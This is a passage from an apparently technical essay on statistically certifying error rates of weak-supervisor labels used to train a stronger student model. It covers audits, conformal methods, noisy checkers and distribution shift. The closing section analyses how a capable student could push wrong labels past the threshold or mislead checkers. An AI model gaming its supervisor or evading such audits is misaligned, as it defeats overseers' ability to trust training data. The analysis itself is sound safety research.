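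The argument holds for any pool. Even if half the questions come from one textbook, all the wrong labels are in organic chemistry, or a rival picked the questions to make the weak supervisor look bad, any given wrong label still has a 1 in 6 chance of being audited. For a fixed pool, the random draw makes the audited and unaudited labels exchangeable. Huang and colleagues write that sampling the calibration set from a large unlabelled dataset makes the two parts i.i.d., but that is true only if the whole dataset was an i.i.d. sample. The guarantee covers only this pool, so if the supervisor labels 10,000 more questions next month, the developer needs a new audit.

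The weak labels and trust scores must be final before the sample for expert checking is drawn. A human supervisor who knows which answers the experts will check may take more care over those, and the audit will then overstate the accuracy of the rest. The checked labels also stop being representative if the developer improves the supervisor's prompt after the audit and relabels the unchecked questions. Drawing the sample last also keeps a student that could influence the labels from knowing which ones the experts will see.

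The developer must draw from the whole pool and can't replace awkward questions afterwards. But the developer can shrink the pool before drawing, because the trust scores are already known. Learn-then-test uses only accepted labels, so checks on labels below the loosest candidate threshold are wasted. By the earlier arithmetic, a 5% target required about 2,400 reference labels to get 380 above a threshold that accepts 16% of the pool. If the loosest candidate accepts 20% of the original pool and the developer draws only from those labels, about 475 checks are enough (own arithmetic).

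Finally, the trust score must not be trained on the audited answers. Candès and colleagues buy expert labels for a small subset, use them to correct the model's uncertainty scores, and apply the correction to the remaining examples. A developer can similarly train a trust score on one random sample, fix all the scores, and then draw a second sample from the remaining labels for the audit.

### High-probability bounds without independent draws

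Conformal risk control for the joint error rate needs only exchangeability, and so does conformal selection if no scores are tied. Learn-then-test assumes i.i.d. examples, but draws without replacement aren't independent. One can either draw with replacement, as Candès and colleagues do, or use a test that remains valid for draws without replacement.

Hoeffding's inequality is such a test. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, trace this to a result that Hoeffding published in 1963. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be draws without replacement from a finite list of numbers, and $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ draws with replacement from the same list. For every continuous convex function $f$,

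$$\mathbb{E}\,f\Big(\sum_i X_i\Big) \le \mathbb{E}\,f\Big(\sum_i Y_i\Big)$$

Sums drawn without replacement vary less, because each high draw leaves fewer high values behind. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the result doesn't apply directly to Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality bounds a probability, which is the average of a step function, and step functions aren't convex. But the proof first replaces the step with an exponential, which is convex. Let $X_i = 1$ if the $i$-th label drawn is wrong, and let $r$ be the error rate among all labels in the pool above a fixed threshold. For the best choice of $\lambda > 0$,

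$$P\big(r-\bar X \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sum_i (r-X_i)} \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sum_i (r-Y_i)} \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The middle step is the 1963 result, and the rest is the usual proof. The relative-entropy bound still holds for the same reason. Both bounds are slightly loose. Serfling showed in 1974 that one can replace $n$ in Hoeffding's bound with $n/(1-(n-1)/N)$, where $N$ is the size of the list. If the audit checks a sixth of the labels above the threshold, this makes the effective sample size about a fifth larger than the number of labels checked.

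The argument doesn't cover the exact binomial p-value, but the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives an exact test. Suppose 200 labels in the pool lie above a fixed threshold and δ is 10%. With i.i.d. draws, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 45 error-free checks. Without replacement, 37 error-free checks certify 5% for all 200 labels together, but 10 wrong labels could still be among the 163 unchecked ones, which is 6.1%. Certifying 5% for the unchecked labels alone takes 50 error-free checks (own arithmetic). In return, the bound applies to the actual share of wrong labels in the batch, while the i.i.d. bound applies only to an underlying error rate.

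### Old benchmarks, related questions and reused checks

To save money, a developer may calibrate on an old benchmark with published answers and apply the threshold to new questions, even though the two sets were not randomly drawn from the same pool. Among the labels that Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept, errors were far more common on some mathematics problems than on general-knowledge questions. A threshold that is safe for one kind of question could therefore be far off for another, depending on how much the data differ. The benchmark's answers may also have been in the weak supervisor's training data, which would make it more accurate on the benchmark than on new questions.

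Near-copies of a question do harm when the audit draws labels in clusters, such as all five of the supervisor's answers to one problem, but not when it draws them one at a time from the pool, because then each copy is equally likely to be checked. The earlier remedy, checking one answer per problem, gives every problem the same weight regardless of how many of its answers the student will train on.

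Copies also matter when the calibration set comes from a different source than the pool. Suppose a developer trains the trust score on part of a benchmark and calibrates on the rest. If the benchmark contains near-copies of its own questions, the score will look better in calibration than it is on the pool. Exact copies can also have tied scores, which the exchangeable version of conformal selection doesn't allow. Adding a tiny random number to each score before the draw breaks the ties.

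Because checks are expensive, developers will also want to compare many trust scores on one calibration set. Suppose that 20 scores each accept labels with a true error rate just over 5%, and that each accepts 45 calibration labels, with no overlap between scores. Each score has about a 10% chance of passing by showing no errors, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one passes and the developer adopts a threshold whose error rate is above 5%. A Bonferroni correction over the 20 scores restores the guarantee, but it raises the minimum number of error-free checks from 45 to 104 (own arithmetic). Choosing the score on half of the checked labels and calibrating it on the other half also restores the guarantee.

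The Bonferroni correction covers only scores that were listed before the audit. If a developer reads the audited mistakes, redesigns the trust score to catch them, and calibrates again on the same labels, the correction doesn't cover the new score, because the developer used those labels to design it. The developer needs a fresh draw from the unchecked labels to calibrate the new score.

### Questions that nobody can check

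Experiments on weak-to-strong training use benchmarks with known answers, so every question can have a reference label. In real use, experts auditing the labels will be able to check the easier questions but will give up on some of the hard ones, where the weak supervisor is also more likely to be wrong.

Suppose 8 of 160 accepted labels are wrong. Experts can settle 120 of the questions, and 2 of those have wrong labels. They can't settle the other 40, and 6 of those have wrong labels. An audit of the questions that experts can settle would find an error rate of about 1.7% on average, when the true rate is 5%. In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2025) produced this kind of bias in survey data on the use of medical care by deleting answers with a probability that depended on the respondent's characteristics. When they calibrated on the remaining answers,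 the prediction sets contained the truth less often than the 90% target.

Reweighting can sometimes correct the bias. If $z$ describes the kind of example, such as its subject and length, each checked example gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{P(\text{checked})}{P(\text{checked} \mid z)}$$

so kinds that experts rarely manage to check count for more. This requires that, among examples of the same kind, whether experts can check a label is unrelated to whether it is right. That is doubtful, because two proofs of the same length in the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. Every kind of example in the pool must also have some chance of a check. Questions beyond every expert fail this condition, and no weight can make up for examples that never appear in the calibration set.

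The developer must also estimate the weights. Feldman and colleagues analysed what happens when all the weights are off by the same amount. If calibration without weights is already too cautious, the guarantee holds even with large errors of this kind in one direction. But the developer needs reweighting when calibration without weights is too lax, and then the guarantee holds only for a narrow range of errors.

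A developer who doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can keep the random draw and count every question that experts can't settle as an error. The procedure then bounds the share of accepted labels that are either wrong or uncheckable, which is at least the share that are wrong (own derivation). But with 380 accepted labels in the audit, a 5% target and δ at 10%, the exact test allows only 13 errors, so the threshold fails if experts can't settle 14 of the 380, even when every other label is correct (own arithmetic).

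The developer could instead remove a class of hard questions from the pool before the draw, but then the student gets no weak labels for them. It may be better to put more effort into each check. An audit needs only a few hundred labels, so the developer can give a question several days of expert time, run a laboratory test, or wait until the outcome is known. This would leave fewer uncheckable questions, though probably still some.

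### When the checker is wrong

Experts who do answer can be mistaken. Let $W$ be the weak label, $R$ the reference label and $Y$ the truth. An audit counts the cases where $W \ne R$, which measures disagreement with the checker. Whenever the weak label is wrong, either it disagrees with the reference label or the reference label is wrong too. Therefore, among accepted labels,

$$P(W \ne Y) \le P(W \ne R) + P(R \ne Y)$$

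If the measured disagreement rate is at most 5% and the checker is wrong on 3% of accepted items, at most 8% of accepted labels are wrong. The 3% must be the checker's error rate on accepted items, which can differ from its rate on the whole pool.

An exact version shows when the checker's errors are harmful (own derivation):

$$P(W \ne Y) = P(W \ne R) - P(W = Y \ne R) + P(W = R \ne Y)$$

The second term on the right covers correct labels that the checker wrongly rejects, and the third covers mistakes that the checker shares with the weak supervisor. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, and the checker is wrong 3% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the audit measures an error rate of 7.7%, which is too high. If the checker is wrong only where the supervisor is wrong too, the audit measures 2%. Shared mistakes are plausible when both are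 models with similar training data, or when the supervisor is a model that learned from text written by people like the checker. If the checker is an exact copy of the supervisor, the two never disagree and the audit finds no errors.

Studies have found that noisy calibration labels can make prediction sets either too cautious or too lax. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets for photographs on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority's answer about 93% of the time. Random noise usually makes the sets larger and therefore safer. But coverage dropped when the noise relabelled the rarest class as the most common one, as a doctor might by marking abnormal scans as normal. Einbinder and colleagues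 also prove that for any noise, some score function makes coverage worse than it would be with clean labels. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise concludes that standard methods can err in either direction on contaminated data.

If the developer knows how the checker errs, they can correct for the errors. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, provided that the noise level is known and the noise depends only on the true label. The second condition fails if the checker does worse on harder questions.

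Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a similar correction to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit α when another model does the judging. They estimate from a small human-labelled sample how often the judge flags wrong answers (TPR) and how often it flags correct ones (FPR). A true failure rate of α should then appear as

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

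A checker that flags 90% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones will flag 6.4% of labels when 5% are wrong. But if it catches only half of the wrong labels that the threshold accepts, the same flag rate means that about 9% of the accepted labels are wrong (own arithmetic). Feng and colleagues allow for sampling error in both estimates, although their cut-off relies on a normal approximation. They also treat the human labels as correct, so the correction depends on how accurate those labels are.

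*Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what is possible without knowledge of this kind. It studies labels that are incomplete but never false. Each weak label is a set of answers that is certain to contain the true one. If a method uses such data to build prediction sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution, then on average over the data it must include each answer in a new example's weak set with probability at least 1 − α, even the answer it is most likely to leave out. The data never show which answer in a weak set is true, so the method must allow for the true one being the one it would most often omit. If experts can only narrow each question down to two answers, prediction sets with guaranteed 90% coverage must therefore contain at least 1.8 answers on average.

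The same reasoning applies to label selection (own derivation). If an expert narrows a question to two answers and the weak label is one of them, the data look the same whether such labels are all correct or all wrong. A guarantee can therefore hold for every distribution only if these labels are all counted as wrong, like the labels on questions that nobody can check. If the expert gives a single answer but errs at an unknown rate, even agreement with the weak label doesn't show that the label is correct, because both could be wrong. Cauchois and colleagues aim only for a prediction set that contains at least one answer the weak set leaves open. For label selection, this corresponds to a bound on how often a check refutes an accepted label.

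Feldman and colleagues recover guarantees about the true labels by making stronger assumptions. Besides reweighting, they offer a method that replaces corrupted labels with predictions from extra information available only for the calibration data, such as a detailed clinical report. The method adds random errors to the predictions so that the replacement labels don't look more certain than they are. Among other conditions, the predictor must be accurate enough that its remaining error depends only on the extra information. They also combine the prediction sets from ordinary calibration, reweighting and replacement into one larger set that is valid if any one of the three methods is.

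For weak labels, the counterpart of the combined set is the strictest of three thresholds. Using the strictest threshold works for the joint error rate, which can only fall as the threshold rises, but not for the selected error rate, which can increase as the threshold rises (own derivation).

### Error rates within groups

Even if the audit and its reference labels are perfect, the audit bounds only the average error, so the errors can still be concentrated in one subject, as in the earlier chemistry example. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of examples and always right but unsure on another. A single confidence threshold would accept the wrong labels first. They suggest correcting the confidence scores separately for each group.

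Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that calibrating prediction sets separately for each group gives every group its own guarantee, provided there are finitely many groups and the data are exchangeable. For weak labels, the developer would divide the pool by something known for every question, such as its subject, and then check a random sample of labels from each part. This also ensures that rare subjects get enough checks.

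The number of checks needed grows with the number of groups, because a check in one group doesn't count towards another. At a 5% target, a single threshold needs about 380 accepted labels in the audit if the true error rate is half the target, so separate thresholds for ten subjects need about 3,800. If the guarantee must hold for all ten at once with δ at 10%, a Bonferroni correction also raises the minimum for each subject from 45 error-free checks to 90 (own arithmetic).

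Finer divisions require still more checked labels. If every question is its own group, the checked labels provide no information about the unchecked ones. When a group has no calibration examples, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues returns a prediction set containing every possible answer. The equivalent for weak labels is to accept none of that group's labels. Questions that nobody can check form such a group.

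## How far can the error rate rise when the data shift?

Developers will want to reuse a threshold on next month's questions, on a new subject or after an update to the weak supervisor, but the guarantee from the random audit no longer holds in those cases. If a threshold accepts 16% of labels, a change in 1% of the pool can raise the error rate among accepted labels from 5% to 11.25%. In published tests of reused thresholds, results ranged from almost no increase in the error rate to an error rate three times the target.

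### What can change

The data have shifted if the calibration examples and the pool come from different distributions. In one kind of shift, called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the supervisor stays equally reliable on each kind of input. Suppose a threshold accepts 20% of labels on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and that 2% of the accepted easy labels and 20% of the accepted hard ones are wrong. If 80% of the calibration questions are easy, the selected error rate is 4%. In a pool that is half easy and half hard, the same threshold gives 8% (own arithmetic).

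The supervisor's accuracy on the same inputs can also change. For example, a model trained before a tax reform will now get some tax law questions wrong, even if the questions look the same as last year's.

A shift can also occur when the developer changes the supervisor or the trust score, for instance by updating the model, rewording its prompt or compressing it to save memory. The same question may then get a different label or score.

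A developer can detect changes in the inputs or the scores without reference labels by comparing the pool with the calibration set. If accuracy drops without changing the scores, someone has to check the new labels to detect it.

### A worst-case bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let ε be this distance between the calibration examples and the pool. For a fixed threshold, let $r$ be the selected error rate under the calibration distribution, $r'$ the selected error rate in the pool, and $a$ the share of the pool that the threshold accepts.

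The quantity $A(E-r)$ has an average of zero under the calibration distribution, by the definition of $r$. In the pool its average is $a(r'-r)$. Its values lie between $-r$ and $1-r$, a range of length 1, and the averages of such a quantity under two distributions can differ by at most ε. Therefore (own derivation)

$$r' \le r + \frac{\varepsilon}{a}$$

When $a$ is 16% and ε is 1%, the added term is 6.25 percentage points. In the invented pool of 1,000 labels, the threshold accepts 160, of which 8 are wrong. If 10 of the accepted correct labels become wrong and nothing else changes, 18 of the 160 are wrong, and the error rate rises by 6.25 points, from 5% to 11.25%.

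A 1% shift in the data can raise the error rate by at most one percentage point if the student trains on every label, but by up to 20 points if the threshold accepts only 5% of the pool. The worst-case increase is larger under a strict threshold because a small change in the pool can affect a large share of the few labels it accepts.

The bound holds for every threshold at once, so it applies to whichever one learn-then-test certifies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the selected labels in the new pool is at most α + ε/a. The bound doesn't cover conformal selection, which also uses the pool's scores to set its threshold.

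Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general result for prediction sets. They define the coverage gap as the amount by which the probability of including the right answer falls short of 1 − α. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ calibration examples followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence after the new example and calibration example $i$ trade places. If each calibration example has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, then

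$$\text{coverage gap} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation distance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. The bound needs no assumption about how the examples depend on each other. If they are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between calibration example $i$ and the new example, so the gap is at most 2ε. When the calibration examples are also i.i.d., a shorter argument in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reduces this to ε.

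For weak labels, a coverage gap corresponds to a rise in the joint error rate. If each wrong label is assigned its trust score and each correct label a score of minus infinity, a label is accepted and wrong exactly when its assigned score exceeds the threshold. This is the same kind of event as a prediction set missing the right answer (own derivation). A 1% distance can therefore raise the joint error rate from 0.8% to 1.8%. Dividing 1.8% by the 16% acceptance rate again gives an error rate of 11.25% among accepted labels.

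Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version in which only the distance between the scores matters. For weak labels, this means the new questions can be longer or cover other topics without weakening the guarantee, as long as the joint distribution of trust scores and errors stays the same. But a developer rarely knows ε. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the two densities, and with weak labels the developer also can't see which labels in the new pool are wrong.

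### Where the new errors fall

Actual damage is often far below the worst case, because many of the new errors have low trust scores and never reach the student. Let μ be the share of wrong labels in the pool, $g$ the share of wrong labels that pass the threshold, and $h$ the share of correct labels that pass. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted label is wrong are

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{g}{h}$$

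When the supervisor makes more mistakes, μ rises, but the selected error rate can stay level if the score drops on the new mistakes, so that $g$ falls.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled by the classifier ResNet-34, then accepted labels for versions of the photographs with altered brightness. At the strongest of five levels of alteration, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 52.8%. With a 10% target, the false labelling rate rose only from 9.85% to 11.75%, and nearly all of the rise was already present at the mildest level. With a 5% target, it rose from 5.00% to at most 5.94%.

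The accuracy figures alone imply a total variation distance of at least 20 percentage points. For a fixed threshold that accepts the same share of the pool, the worst-case bound allows a rise of 48 points (own arithmetic). Two things kept the actual rise to about two points. Conformal selection tightens its cut-off when fewer labels in the pool have high scores, and the accepted share fell from about 65% to 43%. The classifier also tended to give lower scores to wrong labels on the most altered photographs. Only about 11% of these passed the tighter cut-off, while about 16% of the wrong labels on ordinary photographs would have. If the two shares had been equal, the error rate would have been nearly 18% (own arithmetic from the published averages).

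Huang and colleagues conclude that their method is empirically robust to moderate shift, but acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies. Their evidence comes from one classifier and one kind of distortion, which happened to lower the classifier's confidence along with its accuracy. A weak supervisor that was confidently wrong about a new subject would give its new mistakes high scores, and both μ and $g$ would then rise.

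A test on reasoning went much worse. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control to decide how much of a model's step-by-step solution to keep. They limit the share of all solutions in which the kept part contains an error, which is a kind of joint error rate. They trained the score and calibrated the threshold on nested arithmetic expressions, with a 5% target, then applied both to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The kept part contained an error in 14.8% of solutions. In the opposite direction, the figure was 5.1%.

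The 5.1% error rate does not show that the rule is robust, because keeping every step of every arithmetic solution would have produced an error rate of only 8.3%. The transferred rule kept 54.7% of arithmetic solutions whole, and about 8% of these were faulty, close to the rate with no filter (own calculation). The rule came near its target by cutting many solutions short, and the score barely separated good solutions from bad. On GSM8K, about 21% of the solutions kept whole were faulty.

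In the same work, with a single threshold for all arithmetic problems, the error rate was about 2% at the two lowest levels of complexity and 7.3% at the highest. A developer who calibrated on the whole mixture and then labelled only the hardest problems would have exceeded the 5% target. When Cheung and colleagues instead calibrated separately on each of six datasets, the average error rates were all between 4.3% and 5.1%.

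### Groups missing from the calibration set

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail on kinds of data absent from calibration. They used learn-then-test with a Bonferroni correction and δ at 10%. Their simulated data had six groups that differed in error rate and in how well the score worked. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated either on a random sample from all six groups or on only three groups, in which case they tested on the other three.

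| Target selected error rate | Trials over the target, random split | Trials over the target, new groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% |

These figures are for the exact binomial test. At the 10% target, the thresholds accepted 64% of examples under the random split and 62% in the new groups, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would have had no warning of the higher error rate.

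On real data, whether the error rate stayed within the target depended almost entirely on which groups were new. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images on fakes from seven image generators, calibrating on four and testing on the other three. With a 20% target, the error rate never exceeded the target when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the target in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. In a similar test on recordings of faulty machines, with a 40% target, the error rate exceeded the target in 63% of the trials where valves were among the new machine types and in none of the other trials.

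These examples show that an error rate averaged over groups can rise when the mix of groups changes. The calibration data contain enough easy questions to offset the hard ones, but a new pool may not. Weak-to-strong training tends to shift the mix toward hard questions, because reference labels are most plentiful for easy questions and developers most want weak labels for hard ones.

### A changed supervisor or scorer

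A developer might collect calibration labels from a model at full numerical precision and then label the pool with a compressed version to save money. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested changes of this kind in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* by running eight small language models at three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them more extreme.

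In one experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models were used at a single setting (4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5), while prediction sets were calibrated at each of the 12 settings in turn. The sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Averaged over the models, they did so 90.2% of the time when the two settings matched and 63.9% when they didn't, with the worst mismatch giving 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout. On other models and datasets, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or made the sets too cautious.

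These are coverage figures, so they don't show what would happen to the error rate among selected labels, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose a supervisor chooses between two answers and gives its choice a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which raises the supervisor's confidence to 94% (own arithmetic). A label that failed a 90% threshold during calibration now passes, although it is no more likely to be right. With two possible answers, lowering the temperature doesn't change how the labels rank, so a threshold defined as "the top 16% of the pool" would still accept the same labels. The ranking can change if there are more than two answers.

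A trust score can also become uninformative on new kinds of data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested how well their trust-scoring networks transfer, using the AUC, the chance that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one. A network trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.921 on five other multiple-choice question sets, but one trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.556 on the same sets, barely better than chance.

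The 0.921 probably overstates how well the score transfers. It averages scores of at least 0.997 on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA with 0.851 on SciQ and 0.761 on Social IQa. MMLU's auxiliary training file, which has about 100,000 questions, includes training questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a training set of that size and scored the training portions of the five benchmarks, so the network had probably seen many of the ARC and OpenBookQA questions with their answers (own inference). The average for SciQ and Social IQa, 0.81, may be a better estimate.

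Even with the same scorer and supervisor, the error rate among the kept labels varied greatly between benchmarks. For the OLMo supervisor, it was 0% on OpenBookQA, 8% on SciQ and 24.5% on Social IQa. These figures don't show a guarantee failing, because the kept labels were a fixed number of top-scoring ones, not those above a calibrated threshold.

When a score becomes uninformative, $g$ equals $h$ and the selected error rate rises to μ, as in the earlier pure-noise example.

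### Weighting the checked labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can reweight the checked labels, much as in the correction for questions that experts often can't check. Barber and colleagues describe the version for shifted inputs, which Ryan Tibshirani and others introduced for prediction sets in 2019. If $p(x)$ is the density of inputs in calibration and $q(x)$ their density in the pool, each checked label gets the weight

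$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

As before, labels with the same visible features must be equally likely to be wrong in the calibration set and the pool, every kind of input in the pool must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set, and the weights must be accurate.

In the example with easy and hard questions, the easy ones get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the hard ones 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted error rate among accepted calibration labels is then 8%, which is the true rate in the pool.

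The proof of conformal risk control relies on each of the $n+1$ examples being equally likely to be the new one. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) gives a general formula for this probability when the data are not exchangeable. For independent examples with shifted inputs, it reduces to each member's weight divided by the total. Conformal risk control for the joint error rate then picks the loosest threshold at which

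$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(X_{n+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(X_{n+1})} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the threshold accepts label $i$ and the label is wrong. With equal weights, this is the original rule.

If no weight exceeds $W$, the developer can still use the exact binomial test for the selected error rate by keeping each calibration example with probability $w(x)/W$ and discarding the rest (own derivation). The remaining examples are i.i.d. draws from the pool's distribution, so learn-then-test applies to them unchanged. In the example, $W$ is 2.5, and the developer keeps every hard question and a quarter of the easy ones, which leaves about 400 of the 1,000 reference labels.

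Jin and Candès have since extended conformal selection to shifted inputs, as Huang and colleagues note. The weighted p-value of a new label $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\sum_{i} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{E_i = 1,\ S_i \ge S_j\} + w(X_j)}{\sum_{i} w(X_i) + w(X_j)}$$

where the sums run over all calibration labels. With equal weights, this is the clipped p-value from conformal selection. Each weighted p-value is valid on its own, but each depends on the weight of its own label, which breaks the form of dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof relies on. A bound for the whole batch therefore needs an extra selection step.

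In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from pool inputs. Barber and colleagues warn that the method can lose its guarantee even if the data have not shifted, because the correct weights are then all 1 and the estimated weights may differ from that.

Weighting cannot help with hard questions that have no counterpart in the calibration set. Suppose a threshold accepts 160 labels. 140 are for the kinds of questions that the calibration set contains, and 7 of those 140 are wrong. The other 20 are for research-level questions, which the calibration set lacks. The error rate among the accepted labels is 4.4% (7/160) if all 20 are correct and 16.9% (27/160) if all 20 are wrong (own arithmetic).

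The calibration data look the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by reweighting the data. The formula for the weight of a research-level question divides by zero. A classifier trained to estimate weights may hide this problem by giving large finite weights to the hardest calibration questions. Using these weights assumes that the supervisor is as accurate on research-level questions as on those calibration questions. Without that assumption, the developer must treat the 20 labels like those that nobody can check, and either reject them or count them all as wrong.

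### Thresholds for several known settings

Sometimes the developer knows which settings or groups may occur, but not how common each will be. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate a separate cut-off for each inference setting and use the most cautious one. They prove that the resulting prediction sets have the promised coverage in every known setting and therefore in any mixture of them. For weak labels, with a threshold $\hat\lambda_g$ for each group $g$, the counterpart is

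$$\hat\lambda = \max_g \hat\lambda_g$$

As before, taking the strictest threshold is safe only for the joint error rate. For the selected error rate, the developer should choose a threshold that learn-then-test certifies separately in every group, with δ divided by the number of groups. The overall selected error rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it also stays below α however the mixture of groups changes (own derivation).

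In a simulation, Zhou and Wang set a threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to new groups. At a 10% target error rate, this reduced the share of trials over the target from 27% to 1%. It also reduced the share of examples accepted from 62% to 2%, because each group had few calibration examples and the hardest group determined the threshold. When they instead set each group's threshold without a statistical test, at the loosest point where the observed error rate met the target, and again used the strictest, 22% of trials exceeded the target. They note that their method has no formal guarantee for groups outside the calibration set.

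### Allowing for a stated distance

A developer who can't describe the shift may still be willing to assume that it is small. The worst-case bound then shows how much stricter the calibration must be. If the total variation distance is at most ε, certifying

$$r \le \alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{a}$$

under the calibration distribution ensures a selected error rate of at most α in the pool (own derivation). At a 16% acceptance rate and a 5% target, a distance of 0.5% requires a certified rate of 1.875%. The minimum number of error-free checks above the threshold rises from 45 to 122, with δ at 10%. If the distance could be 0.8% or more, no amount of calibration is enough (own arithmetic).

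Total variation is so demanding because it allows the whole change to fall on accepted labels. A developer might instead assume that no kind of example, including wrong labels with high scores, becomes more than Γ times as common or as rare. The odds that an accepted label is wrong can then rise by a factor of at most Γ², so it is enough to certify

$$r \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \Gamma^2(1-\alpha)}$$

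This bound doesn't depend on the acceptance rate (own derivation). With Γ at 1.5, the error rate must be at most 2.3% before the shift to stay within the 5% target after it, and showing that takes at least 100 error-free checks (own arithmetic). But the assumption rules out new kinds of questions, since any kind absent from the calibration set has become infinitely more common.

A developer cannot determine ε or Γ from an unlabelled pool. If they have audited several earlier pools, they could look at how much the error rate changed between those pools, but the next change may be larger.

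### Checking the new pool

A fresh random audit requires no assumption about how the data have changed. It also needs fewer checks than the first calibration if the developer only wants to know whether an existing threshold is still safe, because the developer can check only labels above that threshold. In the earlier example with a 5% target, this reduces the number of checks from about 2,400 to about 380.

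The old reference labels can still help bound the joint error rate. Barber and colleagues suggest fixed weights that shrink with age, such as $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ for some ρ below 1. Unlike weights based on densities, these require no knowledge of the shift, and they leave the guarantee intact if the data are exchangeable, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also points out. However, they reduce the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.99, the weights add up to at most 99, so the lowest possible α is 1%, however many old labels the developer has (own arithmetic).

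Suppose a developer has 1,000 old reference labels and 100 from a random audit of the new pool. If all 1,100 count equally, the joint error rate can exceed α by up to 0.91 times $d$, where $d$ is the distance caused by swapping an old example with a new one. Giving each old label a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 0.50 times $d$, and using only the 100 new labels reduces it to zero (own arithmetic). But 100 labels can't support a joint limit below about 1%, while the weighted set can support one as low as 0.5%.

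## Could a capable student exploit the threshold?

A student can undermine the guarantee only if it influences the labels or their trust scores. In the simplest arrangement it cannot influence either, because a weak supervisor labels a fixed pool and the developer sets a threshold before the student trains on the labels that pass. The errors in the training data are therefore fixed before training begins, however capable or hostile the student is.

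In other arrangements, the student can influence which labels are accepted. The supervisor may grade the student's own answers, the trust score may include the student's confidence, or the student may become the supervisor for the next round. The error rate can then rise far above the target even if the student isn't trying to exploit the threshold, because training and selection favour whatever scores well. Auditing a fresh random sample of the final outputs restores the bound on the error rate, even if the student is trying to get wrong labels accepted. But an audit can't help if the outputs mislead the checkers, and the bound doesn't limit how much harm the permitted errors do.

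### How the student gains influence

When the supervisor grades the student's work, the weak label is the supervisor's verdict that an answer is correct, and the label is wrong if the answer is wrong. Suppose the developer calibrated the threshold on answers from an early version of the student. If training rewards approval, later versions will give more of the answers the supervisor approves, including wrong ones it fails to recognise.

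A trust score that uses the student's confidence can also mislead if the student has already trained on the labels it is scoring, because it will have partly memorised them, mistakes included. It will then be more confident in those labels than in labels on audit questions it has never seen. In the invented pool of 1,000 labels, the threshold accepts 160, of which 8 are wrong. If memorisation lifts another 30 wrong labels and 30 correct ones over the threshold, 38 of the 220 accepted labels are wrong, or 17%, while the error rate estimated from the calibration set is still 5% (own arithmetic).

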